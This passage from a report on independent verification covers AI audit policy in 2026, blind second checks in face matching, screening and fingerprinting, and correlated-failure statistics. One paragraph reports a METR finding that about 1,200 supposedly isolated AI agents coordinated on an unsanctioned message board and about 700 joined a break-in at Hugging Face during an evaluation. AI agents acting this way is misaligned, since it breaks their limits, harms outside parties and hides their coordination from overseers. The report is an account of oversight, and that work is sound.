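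A December 2020 law gave the FAA the power to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees. This should reduce the pressure on them, but it would not by itself have corrected the four-second assumption, because an outside engineer following the same federal guidance could have approved the same analysis. Discovering the mistake required timing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator as they responded to a sensor failure.

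### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Government testers can lose their independence through their budgets. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because the armed services were testing weapons they wanted to buy. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Its work also covers military AI.

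In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that tests AI and weapons systems from 94 staff to 46, comprising 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He also ended the office's contractor support and appointed a new temporary head. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. MIT Technology Review described the changes that June in *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems*.

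Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant work that no law required. The office probably did duplicate some work, since the services have their own testers. But Congress had set it up to repeat and question the services' work, and a second check looks redundant whenever it agrees with the first. Several members of Congress objected that the cuts would weaken oversight of weapons that soldiers' lives depend on.

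The office kept its legal duties. It had been overseeing more than 200 programmes, or two to three per staff member, and the cuts roughly doubled the number per person. The loss of the contractors may matter more, because they did much of the statistical planning and analysis. With fewer people, the office has to examine fewer programmes closely or rely more on the services' own accounts of their tests. Any damage will be slow to appear, because a missile tested less thoroughly in 2026 may be stored for ten years before anyone fires it in a war.

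By IEEE 1012's definitions, the office had technical independence and, on paper, managerial independence. It lacked financial independence because the secretary of the department that buys the weapons also decided how many people could check them. Congress could set a minimum staff or budget by law, though a later Congress could change it.

### Outside assessment of frontier AI in 2026

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise the same questions about who chooses the assessor, who pays and what the assessor can access. Until recently, their developers decided whether outsiders would assess them. In 2026 the White House, several US states and the EU tried to make outside assessment more regular.

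The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page document that President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
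2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In December the companies agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they are due to set standards for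 what the auditors will examine. This could be useful if the auditors can ask for stricter standards, but a company could also write standards that it knows it will pass.

Desai objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise with a thorough investigation and another with a superficial one. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, partly answers the objection in IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), where he calls the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on, and not the only thing it would ever do. Competing companies might have refused a longer document. The signatories also agreed to keep meeting to set standards, so a definition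 of independence would be a sensible early subject.

California has done more to define who can assess AI systems than to require assessments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their technical expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are free from the assessed company's control. It must also have procedures for suspending or removing a designation, for example when an organization issues misleading audit reports.

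No company has to hire an independent assessor. An assessor may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This stops a company from directly buying a favourable result, but the assessor still has the incentive that the Gujarat experiment removed, to please a company that chooses its own assessor and can switch to another the next year.

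A companion law, AB 1405, requires California to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, which assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, as reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication. Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary of both laws by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, likens the new auditors to accounting firms. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that an auditor's reputation keeps it honest. The example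 supports the opposite view at least as well, because Andersen had a great reputation to lose and still approved the accounts of Enron, which chose and paid it.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. It considered the bill premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what the audit should examine. Supporters can reply that competent auditors must be ready when an audit requirement starts, and that the EU delayed its rules when they were not ready. Companies in Illinois already need such auditors.

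The letter is more convincing on qualifications. The law does not require minimum experience, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or proof that an organisation's methods work, so a state designation could make a weak assessor look trustworthy. The agency can add these conditions when it writes its criteria, but the law does not require it to.

The association also fears that the voluntary audit will become compulsory in practice. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a company's having had an audit under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive, so a careful company may buy one for its legal defence. People who want more audits will probably see this as an advantage, but an audit bought mainly to show to a jury may not be very thorough. The association would rather have companies run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems. Those can find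 real problems, but the company that built the system would still be the only one checking it. Not all of the association's members agree with it. OpenAI, for example, supported both California laws.

The Center for Democracy and Technology favours outside assessment, but its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on hiring software as too narrow in scope. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, since an employer could decide that its software did not influence decisions enough to be covered.

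Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most powerful ones, must evaluate those models, and the EU's voluntary code of practice normally calls for independent external evaluators as well. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring these evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators need subject expertise and testing skill, and should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence, and the office may still revise its views.

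A score has an advantage over a simple yes or no, because the best-qualified evaluators may have some tie to the companies they test. METR, a non-profit evaluator, is a good example. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, as described in Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as the attackers. (The section on AI checkers considers the risk that related models overlook the same things.)

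METR's findings embarrassed OpenAI, so the credits evidently did not secure a favourable report, but they still gave OpenAI some control. A company that pays for an inquiry as it proceeds can slow or end it, and an evaluator that hopes to investigate the next incident has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR also depended on OpenAI for the agents' records, as any other evaluator would have.

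Refusing the credits would have made METR more financially independent but might have left it unable to read the evidence. A central fund like the one in Gujarat would avoid that choice. The six companies that signed the accord could each pay in a fixed amount every year, and someone they do not control could decide which inquiries to fund. Six inquiries as expensive as METR's would cost each company $400,000.

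## Organising a two-person check of individual results

No fund will pay to investigate every face that a stadium's software misidentifies. The two people who check the software's match before the club acts on it are best placed to stop such a mistake. How much the second person adds depends on four choices: what that person may see, who settles disagreements, how much time each person has, and whether either can refuse to decide.

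### The four choices

A blind check hides the first person's judgement from the second, and preferably the machine's score too. If the second person's queue contains only accepted matches, they can tell what the first person decided even without a label on the screen. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, point out that mixing in other kinds of decision solves this. In the control room described earlier, adding 25 rejected matches to the 50 accepted ones in the second person's queue would raise the total work from 12.5 to 13.75 hours a day, still far less than the 20 hours for two full checks.

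The organisation should decide how to settle disagreements before the first one happens. The simplest rule is that one rejection stops the match. This suits a stadium ban, but it loses more true matches. If each person wrongly rejects one true match in ten, independently of the other, the club loses 19% of its true matches instead of the 10% it would lose with one checker. Breast screening programmes often discuss disputed cases instead, because missing a cancer is worse than missing a banned supporter. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then have to decide, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Both people should record their judgements before they talk, so that it is clear later whether they agreed or one of them gave in.

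*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people rely more on a machine's answer when they are in a hurry. The club should therefore set the pace by how long the hard matches take, because an average of three minutes per match is little help if a long queue leaves only 20 seconds for the blurred ones.

Both people also need a "can't tell" option, which should count as no confirmation. If the screen offers only "confirm" and "reject", they have to guess when an image can't be compared properly. The fingerprint examiners in Ulery and colleagues' study judged the crime-scene print unusable in 23% of their decisions, and they could also call a comparison inconclusive.

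### One match, checked two ways

Suppose that someone throws a punch at the stadium, and the club searches its database of 50,000 supporters for the attacker, who isn't in it. The software returns the most similar face anyway. It belongs to a season-ticket holder with the same jaw and hairline as the attacker, and the software gives the pair a score of 94%. (The case is invented.)

In an open check, the operator sees the two photographs under a green label reading "match". After three minutes the operator confirms the match, turns the screen towards a colleague and points out the jaw. The colleague looks at the jaw, which is similar in both photographs, and confirms the match after 20 seconds, and the club bans the season-ticket holder.

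In a blind check, the colleague receives the same pair an hour later, without a score or label, in a batch that includes pairs the operator rejected. The colleague has to list the features that agree and those that differ before giving a rating from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). While making the list, the colleague looks at the ears and sees that the earlobes don't match. The colleague's rating is −1 and the operator's was +2, so the case goes to a supervisor, who reads both lists without knowing who wrote them and asks for the turnstile records. The records show that nobody used the season ticket that day, and the club drops the identification.

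The blind check could also have failed if a hood had covered the attacker's ears. Both people would have seen the same jaw and hairline, and both might have confirmed the match. The turnstile records would still have been a reason to doubt the match.

### What a second look catches

Some of the best evidence for blind checks comes from research on fingerprint examination. Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair had one print like those left at crime scenes and one clearer print taken from a known person. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. To make the other pairs hard to tell apart, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar prints.

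In 4,083 comparisons of usable prints from different fingers, examiners wrongly declared a match six times. No two examiners made the same false match, although an average of 23 people examined each pair. A blind second examination would therefore probably have caught all six errors.

Missed matches were far more common. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the true matches they compared, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. Wrong exclusions made up 5.3% of all the true pairs they saw, including those with unusable prints. If these errors had been spread randomly across pairs, two examiners would both have excluded the same true pair about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues put the actual rate at 0.85%, about three times as high, because many examiners made the same mistake on certain pairs. In one pair, the known person's print was so distorted that 15 of 18 examiners excluded it.

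A second examiner would still have caught most of these errors. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, a follow-up by the same team, estimates that an independent examiner would disagree with 81% of wrong exclusions. But when the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they did not repeat 70% of their own wrong exclusions. Much of the benefit of a second check may therefore come from examining the prints again, even if the same person does it. A laboratory with only one examiner could get some of this benefit by having that person recheck the prints after forgetting the case.

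The examiners knew they were being tested, and six false matches are too few to show much about their causes. Four of the five crime-scene prints involved came from the same kind of metal surface, treated with a powder that often made the ridges light instead of dark, so some materials may lead different examiners to make the same mistakes. Professional guidelines at the time required a second examination of matches but not of exclusions, although most of the errors in this study were wrong exclusions.

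When comparing faces, an algorithm may give a better second opinion than another expert. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 57 forensic face examiners three months to rate 20 hard pairs of photographs from −3 to +3 for whether they showed the same person. The researchers averaged the ratings afterwards, so nobody saw anyone else's answer. The median examiner had an AUROC of 0.93, and the best of four algorithms scored 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's gave a median of 1.0, the score when every same-person pair ranks above every different-person pair. Averaging two examiners' ratings was less accurate, and it took four examiners to reach a median of 1.0 without the algorithm.

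The second opinion has to be good. The weakest algorithm scored 0.68, about the same as an untrained student, and adding its opinion to an examiner's made no difference. Ten students together scored 0.88, still below one typical examiner.

A stadium can't simply copy this method. Its software has already picked the most similar faces out of 50,000, so nearly every match in the queue has a high score, and averaging in that score would push every rating up. The club would need a second algorithm that makes different mistakes. A forensic examiner also seems a better choice than a super-recogniser, a person with an exceptional natural ability to match faces, to check a match that could lead to a ban. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found that super-recognisers decide quickly and lean towards "same person", while examiners are slower and have no such leaning.

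### Two radiologists, or one and a machine

Breast screening has tested second checks on a much larger scale. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although only a few women in every 1,000 have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with high scores and one read the rest, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

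*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with two radiologists. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers only needed to show that the rate with AI support was no more than 20% higher, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 18% higher. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, with the same rate of false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

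These results are good, though they don't prove that women lived longer. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 1.4 more than standard reading, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

MASAI also made two changes at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered. For most women in the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms instead of two, and that radiologist saw the software's assessment. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists and sent high-scoring mammograms to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, though this difference may also be due to chance. A machine therefore seems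 able to replace one of the two readers, but neither trial compared showing radiologists its results with hiding them.

A larger trial may help settle how best to use the software. England launched one in November 2026 that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Medication checks that were rarely independent

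In many children's hospitals, two nurses must check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But the second nurse worked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that might influence the other.

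These checks had no measurable effect. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Because so few checks were independent, the study provides little evidence about whether independent checks would have worked.

When the policy left the decision to the nurses, they double-checked 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps the nurses asked for a check because they had a real doubt, so both the nurse and the checker looked properly. More careful nurses may also have asked for more checks, and they would have made fewer mistakes anyway.

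Better evidence is scarce. A 2019 review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies, three of them randomised. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* accepts that good studies are few but defends independent checks when hospitals use them judiciously. A survey of Italian neonatal wards, *Medical error in neonatal units*, gives that view some support. Double-checking the preparation of only high-alert drugs, those most likely to cause serious harm, was better at detecting errors than double-checking every drug. The wards may have differed in other ways, but a nurse who has to check everything could plausibly start to do it by rote.

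### Less effort in pairs

People may also work less hard when they know someone else is checking, even if they can't copy the answer. Psychologists call this social loafing. In Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants worked alone or with a partner on several tasks at once, including checking an automated system for failures. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and as a team they did no better than one person.

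Reduced effort alone probably doesn't explain such a poor result. If a person working alone finds 70% of failures, a 25% drop leaves each partner finding 52.5%. Together they should still find about 77%, if they miss failures independently. So unless the people working alone found nearly every failure, the partners must have tended to miss the same ones.

The effect disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance. They then worked about as hard as people did alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. The stadium could do the same by telling each person how many wrong matches they have accepted, instead of only reporting how many matches the team has processed.

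In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested pairs who work one after the other, as the people at the stadium do. Participants searched 320 noisy, mammogram-like images for a letter E that appeared in one image in ten. In the first experiment the check was blind, and neither person reduced their effort. People working alone found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% that two independent people would be expected to find.

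In the second experiment, people in the second position saw marks that a partner had supposedly made. Cymek had actually placed the marks, all of them correct, in the first three-quarters of the images and left the last quarter unmarked. People in the second position spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for those in the first position, and raised far fewer false alarms. In the last quarter, they found about three of the nine letters, roughly as many as people working alone did.

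Cymek found no clear advantage for either the blind or the open arrangement. But the figure for open pairs comes from the last quarter, when the second person had no marks to follow. It shows that people kept searching when the marks stopped, but not what they would have done with a wrong mark. A session of about an hour is also weak evidence of how people work after years in a job.

### When the machine answers first

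A wrong answer on the screen sways people who match faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 hard pairs of faces. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another person. The researchers showed every pair with each label to different volunteers, so the labels were wrong half the time.

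When two photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly answered "same" 25% of the time if the label said "same", 17% if it said "different" and 19% if there was no label. Whether they were told the label came from a computer or a person made no difference, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than said they distrusted a computer's.

The labels changed how much similarity people needed to see before they answered "same", but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. Asking checkers to look more carefully or to disregard the machine may therefore not help much. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed the on-screen labels even after instructions to ignore them.

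A two-person check can compound an effect of six or eight percentage points. If two of these volunteers judged a wrong match independently, both would accept it 3.6% of the time without a label and 6.3% with a "same" label. The effect may also be larger at work, because a stadium operator knows that the software is usually right, whereas the volunteers had no reason to trust labels that were wrong half the time. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that labels also have more influence when faces are harder to compare, for example because people are wearing masks.

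Hiding a good machine's answer also has a drawback, because a real face recognition system can improve people's accuracy overall. A sensible compromise is for each person to record a judgement before seeing the score. They can still change it afterwards, with the change recorded in the log.

A colleague's answer can sway a second checker just as strongly. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* discusses a European study of real firearms cases, in which the odds that a second examiner disagreed were five times higher if that examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. The gap was wider when the first examiner had higher professional status. Nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so the study can't show whether more disagreement meant fewer errors. But status has no bearing on whether two bullets match, so its effect suggests that some examiners were deferring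 to their seniors.

### Four examiners and the wrong man

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. The bureau searched its database, and an examiner declared a match with Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A retired FBI examiner working on contract confirmed the match, and so did the head of the unit.

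The Spanish police made their own comparison and told the FBI in April that the result was negative. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to defend its identification, and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed fingerprint expert also matched the print to Mayfield. The same day, the Spanish police reported that it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, and the US government later apologised and paid him $2 million.

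A 2006 review by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, and that the FBI's examiners had started to see features in the blurred print that they had first noticed in Mayfield's clear one. The people who confirmed the match knew that a colleague had already made it. The court's expert didn't work for the FBI but also knew its conclusion, so having a separate employer was not enough to make the check independent.

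In Ulery and colleagues' study, no two examiners made the same false match, whereas in the Mayfield case four did. The open checks probably explain part of the difference. But people study this case because it went badly wrong, and the resemblance between the prints might have misled some blind examiners too. The Spanish police provided a useful second check, and their disagreement should have stopped the arrest. It didn't, because the FBI was free to decide that its own examiners were right.

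Face recognition has led to similar mistakes. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the security video to his old driving licence photograph. A detective put that photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody.

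The line-up was nominally a second check, but it was not independent of the software's search, even if the contractor did not know which photograph the software had selected. The software had searched for someone who looked like the man in the video, and the contractor then chose the person in the line-up who looked most like him, so both judgements came from the same images. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest people based solely on face recognition, or on a line-up that follows directly from it.

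Williams's case is not unique. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. Police could probably have ruled out most of these suspects with basic work such as checking alibis.

### When more guards reduce security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards for nuclear sites can make them less secure, partly because a new guard may be the attacker. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. If one guard in 1,000 is dishonest, a site with 100 guards has almost a 10% chance of employing at least one dishonest guard, who could let thieves in.

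This part of the argument holds only if one person can do the damage alone. When two people must both confirm a match before a ban, a dishonest colleague can't get a false match confirmed without the operator's help. But the colleague can still leak the club's database of faces alone, so each additional checker with access to it adds some risk.

Sagan also warned that guards who rely on one another may become less watchful. Suppose that one guard spots 70% of intruders, and that each extra guard lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points. If they miss intruders independently, two guards together spot 80%, three spot 78% and four spot only 68%, less than one guard alone. Under the same assumption of independence, adding a second guard does harm only if each guard's rate falls below about 45%. A smaller drop would be enough if the guards tend to miss the same intruders.

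Finally, managers may take more risks because a second check makes them feel safer. Suppose the stadium's software produces ten false matches a week, and the only checker wrongly accepts one. A second checker would stop half of these mistakes, leaving one wrongful ban every two weeks. The club then lowers the software's threshold to catch more offenders, and false matches rise to 40 a week. If both checkers perform as before, the club makes two wrongful bans a week, twice as many as when it had one checker. It can avoid this by keeping the threshold fixed until it has measured how many errors get past both checkers.

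### Signs of a check in name only

Near-total agreement is the easiest warning sign to find in a log. In Ulery and colleagues' study, examiners were unanimous on only 48% of the pairs of prints from the same finger and 33% of those from different fingers. Any two people would agree more often than that, because these pairs were hard and each had many examiners. Still, a club should be suspicious if its log shows 2,000 blurred matches and no disagreement. To check whether the agreement is real, it could give a sample of accepted matches to someone who doesn't know the earlier answers. If this person disagrees with 8 in 100 and the usual second checker disagrees with 1 in 1,000, the second checker is probably copying the first.

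Very short review times are another sign, because someone who confirms a match two seconds after opening it can't have compared the faces properly. The club should look mainly at the times for blurred or disputed images, since a quick answer about a sharp photograph may be fine. Long review times are less informative. The nurses' double-checks averaged more than six minutes and still made no measurable difference.

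Planted errors give more direct evidence of how much a checker misses (a later section explains how to run such a test). Airports use this method, inserting fake threats into X-ray images of bags, because screeners often miss things they rarely see. If the club uses open checks, some of its planted mismatches should come with a false confirmation from the operator, as a real mistake would. If the colleague accepts 15 of 20 mismatches marked as confirmed but only 4 of 20 similar ones without the mark, the colleague can evidently tell the faces apart, and the club should stop showing the operator's answer.

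## Calculating how much a second check adds

Two error rates can be multiplied to get the chance of both errors only if the errors are independent. If one person makes a mistake in 1 case in 100 and a second person overlooks 1 mistake in 100, multiplying the rates on that assumption gives 1 uncaught mistake in 10,000 cases. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) warns against multiplying rates when errors are linked, using an example in which an operator has to reopen two valves after maintenance. The system works as long as one valve is open, and the operator forgets a valve of this type 1 time in 100. The valves are next to each other, and in this example an operator who forgets one is certain to forget the other. The chance that both stay closed is therefore 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that multiplying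 would give.

Most second checks fall somewhere between these two extremes.

### The covariance formula

Let *b* be the chance that the builder makes an error on a particular case, and let *t* be the chance that the checker misses that error. Both chances vary from case to case. If the builder and the checker don't influence each other, the chance that an error gets past both of them on a given case is *b* × *t*. The overall escape rate is the average of this product over all the cases that occur in use. Writing E for an average,

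P(escape) = E[*bt*].

The covariance of *b* and *t* is E[*bt*] − E[*b*]E[*t*], the average of the product minus the product of the averages. Rearranging gives the formula that Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to AI models that write and check software:

P(escape) = E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The first term is the product of the two average error rates. The second term corrects this product, and is positive if the checker tends to miss more errors on the cases where the builder makes more.

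Suppose that software copies drug doses from doctors' letters into a hospital's records, and a nurse checks each dose against the letter. In this invented example, 90% of the letters are typed and the rest are handwritten. The software gets 5% of the typed letters wrong, and the nurse misses 15% of those errors. Both do worse on the handwritten letters, where the software gets 55% wrong and the nurse misses 65% of the errors.

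| Letters | Number | Software errors | Errors the nurse misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 18,000 | 900 | 135 |
| Handwritten | 2,000 | 1,100 | 715 |
| All | 20,000 | 2,000 | 850 |

The software's average error rate is 10%. The nurse's average miss rate is 20%, counting every letter equally (0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65%). If the two failed independently, the escape rate would be the product of these averages, 2%, or 400 wrong doses. The actual escape rate is 4.25%, or 850 wrong doses, and the difference of 2.25 percentage points is the covariance. The coincident-failure ratio is the actual escape rate divided by the rate expected under independence, which here is 4.25 / 2, or about 2.1.

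The nurse still catches more than half of the errors, so the check is worth having. But 84% of the errors that get through are in the handwritten letters, which the nurse's average miss rate doesn't show. If training stopped the nurse from missing any errors in typed letters, the average miss rate would fall from 20% to 6.5%, but 715 wrong doses would still get through. Halving the miss rate on handwritten letters would lower the average only to about 17%, but would cut the number of wrong doses to about 490.

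The coincident-failure ratio can also be misleading on its own. The training on typed letters would raise the ratio from 2.1 to 5.5 even though fewer errors escaped, because the number of escaped errors predicted under independence would fall faster than the actual number. A nurse who missed half of the errors in every kind of letter would have a perfect ratio of 1 but let 1,000 wrong doses through.

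Adding a second nurse of the same ability, who checks without seeing the first nurse's result, would reduce the number of wrong doses from 850 to 485. Multiplying the averages would predict 80. The first nurse catches 58% of the errors, but the second catches only 43% of those that remain, because most of the remaining errors are in handwriting that both nurses find hard to read.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

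Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write a program for the same task and the system uses the majority's answer. They imagined a large population of programmers. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of them whose programs would fail on it. If an engineer picks two programmers at random, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs,

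P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. Separately written programs therefore fail independently, on average, only if all inputs are equally hard.

They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. They actually do so in 26% (half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6²), although neither coin affects the other.

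A builder and a checker do different jobs, so the formula for them has a covariance instead of a variance. The covariance can't be negative if harder cases are harder for both. For any two cases, the builder is at least as likely to err on the harder one, and the checker is at least as likely to miss the error there. The difference in *b* multiplied by the difference in *t* is therefore never negative, and the average of that product over random pairs of cases is twice the covariance. A checker who did best where the builder did worst could make the covariance negative, as the later section on designing checks discusses.

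Programs that rarely fail can still tend to fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, nearly 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and even the hardest input causes only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Yet two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, because all the failures fall within the remaining 1% or so of inputs. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but in this example it takes 17.

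Adding programs can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers get a particular input wrong, a majority vote of three programs is wrong on it 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single program. As the number of programs grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on that input.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of independence on real programs. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students knew why independence mattered and were told not to discuss the work with one another.

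Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 for each program so that the entry tests would not remove the same common faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

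Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same case if their failures were independent. Based on their figures, the expected number is about 126 cases in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. They counted 1,255, which is about ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

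The overlap varied greatly from pair to pair. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those cases. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The program that failed most often, 9,656 times, shared only 15 failures with another program, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Evaluators therefore have to measure a checker's independence relative to a particular builder, as Ghanem also argues.

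Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. This second mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the other did. Neither mistake came from an ambiguity in the specification.

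Programs could also fail together without containing the same fault. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes faults in seemingly unrelated parts of different programs that caused failures on the same inputs. The detailed analysis was published as *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990). Conversely, a shared fault need not cause many shared failures. The cosine mistake made individual programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Counting the faults two programs share is therefore a poor substitute for running both on the same cases.

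### The dispute over the experiment

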